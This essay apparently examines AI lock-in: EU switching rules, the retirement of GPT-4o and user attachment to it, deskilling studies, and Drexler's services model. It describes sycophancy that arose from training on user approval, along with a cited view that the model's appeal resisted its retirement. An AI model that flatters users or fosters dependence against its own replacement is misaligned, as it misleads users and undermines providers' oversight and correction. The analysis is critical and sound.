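The Oracle comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI models are good at translating code between languages. An agent could probably convert much PL/SQL into portable code for a fraction of what it used to cost. Checking that the new code is correct is harder. When the US tax agency rewrote its old programs in Java, much of the difficulty was in comparing outputs and deciding which differences mattered. Agents can run the comparisons, but they cannot know that a difference will make a pensioner's letter wrong unless someone tells them what the letter is for or they find it written down.

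So agents help most where a company has kept good records of what its systems should do. They also help competitors more than the existing provider. An AI company has good reason to build an agent that brings in a rival's customers, as Microsoft once made it easy to open WordPerfect files in Word, but little reason to build one that helps its own customers leave. As long as rivals can reach the customer's data and instructions, one of them will probably offer to handle the switch.

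Companies would still depend on the coding tools themselves. A company that lets agents write and rewrite all its software can leave almost any software supplier, but it needs an agent to do so, and its programmers may lose the habit of working without one. For now, it can choose among agents. GitHub Copilot led this market after its release in 2022, and Okta's records show that Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code grew very quickly from spring 2025. Many large firms have stayed with Copilot, which was still the most used coding product in a16z's 2026 survey. Lock-in to any one coding tool therefore looks moderate, but companies are likely to become more dependent on having some such tool.

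### The European Union's switching rules

One chapter of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, aims to make it easier for customers to switch between "data processing services". These are services that give customers on-demand access, over a network, to a shared and adjustable pool of computing resources, including rented infrastructure, development platforms and finished software. The definition does not mention AI. It seems to cover a model that a company runs on its own servers and sells by the token, but it does not cover one that customers download and run themselves.

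The notice period for switching can be at most two months. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move while keeping the service running, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data before the provider deletes it. Since January 2024 providers have been allowed to charge no more than the move costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all. After that date they can still pass on the cost of transferring data for customers who use two services side by side, as every firm with a backup service does, and contracts can still include a penalty for ending a fixed term early.

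The Act covers the data that customers put in and the data their use generates, so an AI customer's prompts, documents and past conversations should be exportable in a common machine-readable format. It excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, which would certainly include the model itself. A fine-tuned copy is a harder case because it combines the customer's examples with the provider's model.

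The Act also does not guarantee that things will work as before. Only providers of basic infrastructure must help customers reach comparable results on the new service, while sellers of platforms and software must open their interfaces and export the data. An insurer that moves its claims agent would therefore get its prompts and records back, but would still have to make the new model handle the ten steps reliably.

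In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting some older contracts from most of the switching duties, though providers would still have to phase out switching charges. The exemption would cover contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025 for services other than basic infrastructure, where the provider had largely adapted the service to one customer or was a small or mid-sized company. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Its effect on AI would be limited because many firms have signed their AI contracts after the cutoff date, but early buyers of custom-built systems are the most likely to find leaving difficult.

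These rights all belong to customers who have decided to leave. When a provider withdraws a model its customers want to keep, the switching rules help them retrieve their data but do not require the provider to keep the model running.

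## The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days and retired it in February 2026. It offered a newer model, but some users didn't want it. They could stay with OpenAI throughout, so they were locked in to a single model rather than to a provider. Some felt they were losing a friend, a loss that money could not easily make good.

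### Two withdrawals in six months

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech, in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models without warning. Some users complained that this had broken their working methods, and others missed the model's personality (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). That Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4o would return and called it "a mistake" to have suddenly removed models that people depended on in their work.

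Only paying users got the model back. Altman said OpenAI would watch how many of them used it before deciding how long to keep it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In late September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models when a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had chosen. This led to more petitions.

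On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that most use had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Some thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters on 28 February, and by October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

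The often-repeated figure of 800,000 users who lost the model is an estimate, calculated as 0.1% of 800 million weekly users. That weekly total is plausible, since the service had 700 million the previous August, but OpenAI's 0.1% referred to people who chose the model on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez used an estimated 100 million daily users instead and got about 100,000 people. The total number of GPT-4o users could be larger than a daily count suggests. If 100,000 people chose it each day, but each used it only one day in three, it had 300,000 users.

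OpenAI's settings also kept the percentage low. Free users could not select GPT-4o, and ChatGPT kept moving paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand, as one petition complained. If 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work built around the model, and 27% expressed emotional attachment. Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence (93 of 192) also expressed attachment, which suggests that many of these people saw the model as both a colleague and a companion.

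The way OpenAI made the change mattered too. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights or consent more often than other posts (27.7% versus 14.9%), but they were not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai interprets this to mean that people who feel forced into a change turn a private loss into a public demand, although the study can show only that mentions of lost choice and the language of rights or consent appear together.

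The share of posts that express attachment depends heavily on whose posts a researcher reads. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) coded 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. But more than 90% of the posts came from X, and the Japanese and English speakers who post there may differ in other ways.

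Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the 57,419 intelligible posts by main theme. The most common theme was OpenAI's handling of the dispute and whether users could trust the company (15.3%), just ahead of experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, such as a rival's model. Wu also recorded the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o, allowing up to two per post.

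| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and quality of response | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public interest and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared history | 11.4% |

These categories are approximate. One person recoded 200 posts by reason. For the six reasons in the table, their agreement with the majority of five AI models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu has not yet tested the coding of themes in this way.

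None of these percentages describes GPT-4o's users as a whole. Users who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to post under #keep4o. The accounts Wu studied averaged nearly ten posts each, so a few very committed people could have written much of the total. Even if GPT-4o had only 100,000 daily users, 6,270 accounts would equal about 6% of that number, and some may have belonged to people who never used it. People may also exaggerate their grief for an audience, or give a respectable reason in place of the real one. Some users were certainly attached to GPT-4o, but only a survey of a random sample of users could show how common this was.

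### Work fitted to a model, and attachment to it

Individual users fit their work to a model much as firms and Pentagon staff do. Suppose a novelist has found that GPT-4o writes good dialogue when she asks for three versions and combines them. If the new model returns three nearly identical versions, she has to find another method. One of the people Lai quotes, who used GPT-4o in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Such disruption is mostly temporary, because a user like the novelist will probably be about as productive as before once she has a new method.

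Some people depend on a model without having chosen it. OpenAI also sells GPT-4o through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. It will remove GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini from the API on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that their add-on software may be running on one of these models. Like the owners of the undocumented telephone lines, those who do not know they depend on a model cannot plan to replace it.

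Attachment differs from a working habit in that a better product does not make up for the loss. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". To this user, a newer model with the same conversations and interface was somebody else. In Emerson's account, dependence falls as people find the same thing elsewhere, but someone attached to one model believes they cannot find it elsewhere. Lai contrasts this with Jaime Banks's study of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, after which some users tried to recreate their companion on another service. Lai found few accounts of GPT-4o's defenders moving to another service, though some people tried to build copies through the API, using the original model's answers as training material.

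The complaint that newer models had lost their empathy is partly testable. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) wrote 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and ran each one five times with each of three OpenAI models. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences that could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41 for GPT-4o) but more likely to give advice best left to professionals. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

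If these scores are right, some people were holding on to a model that was no more empathetic than its successor and less safe in an emergency. But the test left out much of what the protesters said they valued, because its scripted user had no history with any of the models. Familiarity could make one model feel warmer than another even if a stranger would rate them the same. The test also used GPT-5-mini, whereas OpenAI was offering GPT-4o's remaining users GPT-5.2.

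### Stored memory

OpenAI keeps a user's ChatGPT conversations when it changes the model. After GPT-4o was retired, old conversations and projects continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users who were attached to GPT-4o therefore still had a reason not to move to a rival, because their history was with OpenAI. This meant the company could remove the model and still keep many of its customers.

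Switching to a new AI system gets harder the longer someone uses the old one. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* argues that the imbalance between user and system deepens with each recorded conversation, since the system keeps and combines details that the person forgets. Suppose someone has spent a year telling a chatbot about a divorce, an illness and a search for work. They could download the transcripts but would struggle to say which of the hundreds of details had made its advice useful, so they could not easily brief a replacement. The paper predicts a weaker effect where users can see and delete what the system remembers.

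Memory may also increase attachment, since being known is part of what people value in a companion. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts that cited personal support or a shared history also cited trust or the relationship itself. This is only suggestive evidence because the category covers any shared history, not just the stored memory feature.

### Training on users' approval

GPT-4o did not organise the petitions or the vigil. VentureBeat reported one researcher's view that the campaign was evidence the model had become so good at catering to people that it shaped their behaviour in ways that resisted its own retirement. The way OpenAI trained the model could produce this result without the model planning it.

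OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check.

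An invented example illustrates how the balance can tip. Let $P$ be an answer's score on the main signal, $U$ its score from user feedback and $w$ the weight on feedback:

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,U$$

Suppose a man asks whether to leave his job and put his savings into a restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of 0.1 and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.54. If the weight on feedback is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60. The flattering answer scores higher whenever that weight is above one third, even though nobody has told the model to flatter anyone.

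Before the launch, some expert testers said that the updated model felt slightly off, but the company's automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted the users and launched the update. It finished the release on 25 April, began to undo it on 28 April and later called the launch "the wrong call". Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy at the time.

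The campaigners weren't defending the April update, which lasted only a few days. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models, so it is reasonable to think that approval helped make GPT-4o likeable, though nobody outside the company can say how much. Attachment doesn't require one particular training mistake, either. A few days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, a family of models from Anthropic.

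OpenAI wanted people to like its product, but it does not seem to have wanted them to become so attached to one version. It presented GPT-5's lower level of "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement on GPT-4o, and after the April episode it admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Users' resistance to the model's removal was therefore a side effect of deliberately training it to be appealing. The first statement also said that OpenAI would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should discourage crude flattery but might not reduce dependence, since people will also find it hard to give up a model that satisfies them for years.

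### Why the first withdrawal failed and the second held

Users won GPT-4o's return in August 2025 but did not prevent its retirement in February 2026, when fewer people relied on it. In August it had been the default until the day OpenAI removed it, so the change affected all ChatGPT users at once. By February only paying customers could select it, and few did. Louder protest does not explain the difference, because in Wu's data posting was highest around the February retirement.

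OpenAI had also met some of the objections. It said that the August complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the model's warmth. Users got two weeks' notice this time, after getting none in August, and developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API. These steps removed reasons to protest for users who mainly wanted a friendlier tone or time to adapt, but not for those who would accept only GPT-4o.

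Keeping the model had meanwhile become riskier. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, according to 量子位. Small (2026) notes that several wrongful-death suits name the model. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its announcement, but they probably made a second reversal less attractive.

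Naito worries that attachment makes later corrections harder, so that providers keep old models running despite known flaws. The August reversal partly supports this, since OpenAI restored a model that it considered worse for emotional reliance and kept it for six more months. The February retirement suggests that attachment constrains a provider less if the provider first moves most users to other models. Paying users had leverage over OpenAI in August, but it depended on a great many of them using GPT-4o, and OpenAI controlled the settings that reduced their number.

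### What providers promise about retiring models

ITPro reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. ChatGPT users got 15 days, whereas Platformer had argued for at least several months. API customers have a firmer promise. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action.

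Even that promise is in dispute. On 30 October 2026 a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the January shutdown of GPT-4o came "without required notice". Digital Matters published its warning 86 days before the shutdown. If OpenAI first announced the date that month, it gave about half the notice its policy requires.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it has released publicly. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses. Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number, according to a company statement quoted in Häggström's *On model weight preservation*. Storing weights is cheap by comparison, but users can't use a stored model until somebody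 runs it again. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full retirement process, available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make other past models available again but gives no date.

GPT-4o's supporters now ask for less than they did at first. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. It pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and acting autonomously. OpenAI had not replied by October. Publishing the weights would protect users from another withdrawal, but OpenAI could no longer correct or recall the model. The ratings the coalition cites also do not cover emotional reliance, the subject of the lawsuits.

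OpenAI has continued to retire models. In November 2026 it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, which had been on sale for only a few months, and the model's fans complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

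## People who lose the AI they have worked with

GPT-4o's users could move to another model. Someone who loses AI altogether has to do the work unaided, and switching providers doesn't help if they no longer know how. To find out whether people can still work unaided, researchers have to take the AI away and compare those people's work with their earlier work, or with the work of similar people who never had AI. A few researchers have done this with doctors, students and programmers.

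### Doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools can analyze the camera video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each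 of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Fortune reported that the result surprised Romańczyk (Rogelberg, 2025).

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from other changes that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why many of the patients had come. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which may be partly chance, since an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one.

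Another of the study's figures suggests that the patients may have changed. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Randomised trials have found that these tools raise the rate by about eight percentage points. If the patients had been the same, the rate with AI should have been higher than 28.4%, unless the doctors had become worse even with help.

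Lack of practice is also a poor explanation, because the doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in those months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to support become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor could probably correct such a lapse of attention much faster than regain a lost skill.

Nobody has yet replicated the Polish result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) describe the closest later test, a Norwegian trial, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The trial counted examinations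 that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI from day to day, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, any loss might fade once the tool is gone.

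The Norwegian trial is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it. The less experienced ones were still learning, and about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, long enough for ordinary improvement to hide a loss of skill. The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. The margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall in detection to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but three years of experience could have made up for a loss there too. The Polish study justifies running a better trial, but it is weak evidence that experienced doctors forget how to find adenomas.

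### Students who practise with a chatbot

Students have not yet acquired the skill that the doctors may have lost, so AI can do harm simply by taking over the practice. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam with no books or computers. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three arms, which differed only in the practice period:

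- The control classes had their textbooks and notes.
- The "GPT Base" classes also had a chat program built on GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT.
- The "GPT Tutor" classes had the same program with extra instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solutions and common mistakes, and the program gave hints and did not reveal the answer.

| Arm | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
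|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because the scores were low. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control classes averaged 0.32 in the exam, which pupils took on their own. The GPT Base classes scored about 0.05 less, even though they had done better in practice.

This is more likely to have happened because pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch" than because it made mistakes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that their most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot got the practice problems right only 51% of the time, so the researchers matched each exam problem with the practice problem it resembled. Where the chatbot had made more reasoning errors in practice, its users did not do significantly worse in the exam than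 the control classes.

The tutor avoided the damage but did not measurably improve learning. Pupils who used it scored more than twice as well in practice but no better in the exam, though they thought they had done better. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. People who cannot tell that a tool is leaving them less skilled have no reason to use it differently.

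The problem remains with newer models. In Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, adults solved fractions with help from GPT-5, which already had the right answers, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those problems, and a control group that never had help solved 74%. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid being dropped by asking the AI. A second experiment, with 585 people, replaced this filter with a test taken before anyone used the AI. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%, and the AI group was no longer significantly more likely to skip problems.

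In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap, though the groups had done about equally well on the first test. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget fractions. The AI group had missed some practice and perhaps got used to quick answers, and nobody knows whether a year of using AI this way would do more harm or whether people would adjust.

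### Programmers who learn with AI

Employers might worry more about staff who learn on the job than about school mathematics. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

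The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. The paper gives this as 17%, but it is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster either, because some members spent several minutes writing a single question.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

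| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

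The groups were very small, and more motivated programmers may have asked better questions. But the people who asked the AI only about concepts took barely longer than those who had it do the whole task, and they scored far higher, so learning with AI need not be slow.

The assistant in this experiment answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents, which edit the programmer's files directly, leave even less for the person to do, and Shen and Tamkin expected them to be worse for learning. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent and the others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent worked faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well. With the agent, beginners submitted work as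 good as that of stronger students, so a teacher or manager looking only at the result could not have told them apart.

The students who had used the agent said they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Unlike the Turkish pupils, they knew about this drawback and accepted it.

### Preferring AI and needing it

Developers' reluctance to work without AI may be sensible. METR's productivity experiment ran into trouble when developers refused to work without it. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they were not submitting certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

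This behaviour makes the measured time saving too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour and doesn't speed up the rest, so it saves 20 of the 50 hours, or 40%. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks where AI helps, the remaining seven take 35 hours by hand and 27 with AI, a saving of only 23%. METR's raw figures were an 18% speed-up for developers from its first experiment and 4% for new recruits, and it thinks the true gains were probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the tedium of working without AI.

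To separate preference from lost skill, let $u$ be the time a task takes a person unaided and $a$ the time it takes with AI. The benefit of having the AI is

$$u - a$$

The benefit grows when the tool improves and $a$ falls, but also when the person gets worse and $u$ rises. People will refuse to give up the AI in both cases, so a survey of their preferences can't show which has happened. The developer with the 20-hour task might have needed 20 hours in 2022 as well, which would mean they had not lost any skill at it. Detecting deskilling requires measuring $u$ before and after people start using the AI, as the colonoscopy studies did.

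People can also become unable to go back to working without AI even if no one's $u$ changes. If a company lets five of its fifteen programmers leave because the other ten can do all the work with AI, it has lost a third of its capacity to work without AI, even if the ten who stay are as good as ever.

### How skill loss feeds on itself

Deskilling differs from most switching costs because using the service can itself make leaving more expensive. The process has four steps:

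1. A person hands a task to the AI and so practises it less.
2. With less practice, the skill fades, or never forms in the first place.
3. Working without AI now takes longer or gives worse results, so leaving costs more.
4. Because the AI's advantage has grown, the person uses it for more tasks, including ones they used to do themselves.

Suppose a translator needs four hours for a document by hand and one hour with AI, so the AI saves her three hours. After two years in which she has hardly translated anything herself, the same document takes her six hours by hand, and the AI saves her five, even though it hasn't improved. If her time is worth £30 an hour, the most she would pay for its help on each document has risen from £90 to £150. No single provider can charge her that much while others offer the same thing, but she has still lost some of her skill.

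The school and programming experiments support the first two steps of the loop for people who are still learning, and the third follows by arithmetic. The evidence for the last step is less direct. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. But this doesn't show that people ask for more help when their skills weaken, and nobody has followed the same people through the whole loop. The loop may well slow down by itself, since most people keep some practice and a skill can only fade so far.

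*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only in small groups, while usage records cover millions of people but do not show whether they are learning. The paper also points out that these records mostly reflect people applying skills they already have, so a shortage of new experts could develop for years before anyone noticed. The tax agency, many of whose old programmers are now eligible to retire, is an example of where such a shortage can lead.

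### Skills that people gave up safely

The usual reply is that people have given up many skills to machines and are no worse off. Few adults do long division by hand, and hardly anyone campaigns to bring it back. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites research linking satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory and spell checkers to worse spelling. Most people accept both losses, and practicing a skill they don't need would take time from other things.

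The reply is a good one when the tool is reliable, its users can notice when it goes wrong, and they have something to fall back on if it fails. Calculators meet all three conditions. They almost never make mistakes, anyone with a rough sense of the answer can spot a typing error, and a phone can easily replace a broken calculator.

AI is getting closer to meeting the first condition, reliability. The chatbot that solved half of the Turkish school's problems dates from 2023, and current models rarely fail at school mathematics. But greater reliability makes the second condition harder to meet, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. The skill that fades is also often the one needed to notice an error. A manager who cannot add can still see that a restaurant bill of £4,000 is wrong, but someone who has never debugged a program may not recognise a fault in one. Anthropic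 says it ran its study partly because people will need such skills to oversee AI in high-stakes work, in which case losing them matters even if nobody ever takes the AI away.

For the third condition, another provider or a model on the user's own computer is usually an adequate fallback, except where no AI is allowed or available, such as at a secure site or in a hospital whose network is down. The Pentagon staff who lost Claude could go back to Excel because they still knew how to use it.

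Together, the conditions suggest that forgetting how to spell is harmless but forgetting how to find adenomas would not be. A doctor who misses one doesn't find out at the time, and if the AI fails, the doctor is the only fallback in the room. Much programming falls between the two. A fault in a personal website shows up quickly and does little damage, but a fault in a payment system may go unnoticed for longer and do more damage.

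### How aviation keeps pilots flying by hand

Airline pilots have dealt for decades with the sudden loss of an automated system they rely on. The autopilot flies most of a normal flight, but it can disconnect when its instruments fail, and then the crew must take over at once, often in bad conditions. Bastani and colleagues note that overreliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it less. In a January 2013 safety alert, the agency asked airlines to give crews opportunities to fly by hand on ordinary flights, for instance when the workload is low.

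To carry passengers, American airline pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator. In simulators they practise flying by hand at low speed and without reliable airspeed readings. Simulators let pilots fail safely and let airlines rehearse emergencies that a pilot might never meet in a career.

After the Polish study, experts called for something similar in medicine, including performance monitoring and regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. The doctors in the study were in effect already getting that practice, because the AI was off on some days and they did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. If the fall in detection was real, practice alone did not prevent it. Pilots also take regular tests, and an examiner can stop them flying if they fail. Measuring each doctor's detection rate without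 AI and acting on it would be closer to the aviation model than just switching the AI off.

Tests without AI may work for programmers too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a programming website that does not prevent AI use. Its results are consistent with the idea that AI-free qualifying contests filter out people who use AI to avoid practising, but not those who use it to support their practice. These people chose to enter programming competitions, so the effect on ordinary staff could be weaker.

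Few employers require practice without AI, probably because it puts them at a disadvantage. While a programmer works by hand, competitors' programmers are using AI, and the employee may later take the skill to another firm, as David said of typists. In aviation, a regulator that can ground pilots solved this by making every airline pay for practice. Medical licensing bodies could do the same, and schools can still hold exams without computers. Software companies have no such body, so programmers will mostly have to decide for themselves how much to practise.

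## Whether power can build up when no one seeks it

Nobody has shown that any machine in the cases so far tried to make itself hard to remove. Some AI safety researchers hope the most advanced AI will make no such attempt, and will be a collection of tools that people can use and replace as they please. Whether people would then keep power depends partly on what they build around the tools and on what happens to those whose work the tools take over.

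### Drexler's case for services

When Eric Drexler wrote *Reframing superintelligence*, many researchers pictured advanced AI as a single, highly intelligent agent with goals for the whole world. They expected such an agent to seek power, because surviving, keeping its goals intact and controlling more resources would help it reach almost any large goal. Drexler accepts this reasoning for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but argues that practical tasks are, or can be, limited in both.

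His main example is machine translation. A system that translates a sentence is finished when the sentence is done, and having more computers or running for longer would not give it a reason to do anything else. This is true however intelligent the system is, because a very capable system can work on a very small task. Developers also train their systems for quality and low cost. A translator that spent computing time on its own survival would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so training would tend to remove that behavior.

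Drexler thinks many such services together could do everything a general agent could. Some would translate or design circuits, while others would ask users what they want, choose suitable systems, check the results and develop new services. An airline works somewhat like this, since no employee could run it alone. A customer could also have several independently built systems propose answers and others criticise them, so that a misleading answer would have to get past every critic.

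He does expect something like self-preservation to appear in the economy as a whole. He writes that AI systems "can best avoid being scrapped by providing valuable services". He calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light without planning to. He also points out that the security software that protects a program still lets its owners upgrade or replace it.

In the cases of the telephone network and the tax file, the software's own behavior was never the main obstacle to replacing it. A service becomes valuable partly because people arrange their work around it, and that same reliance can keep it in use after its owners want to retire it.

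Drexler does not think a world of AI services is safe in itself. He expects some services to be seductive, meaning that people welcome them despite being harmed. He also thinks organisations using AI services would naturally pursue the resources and control that the services themselves have no reason to pursue. Interacting services might even behave together like an agent that nobody designed, a possibility he says needs further study.

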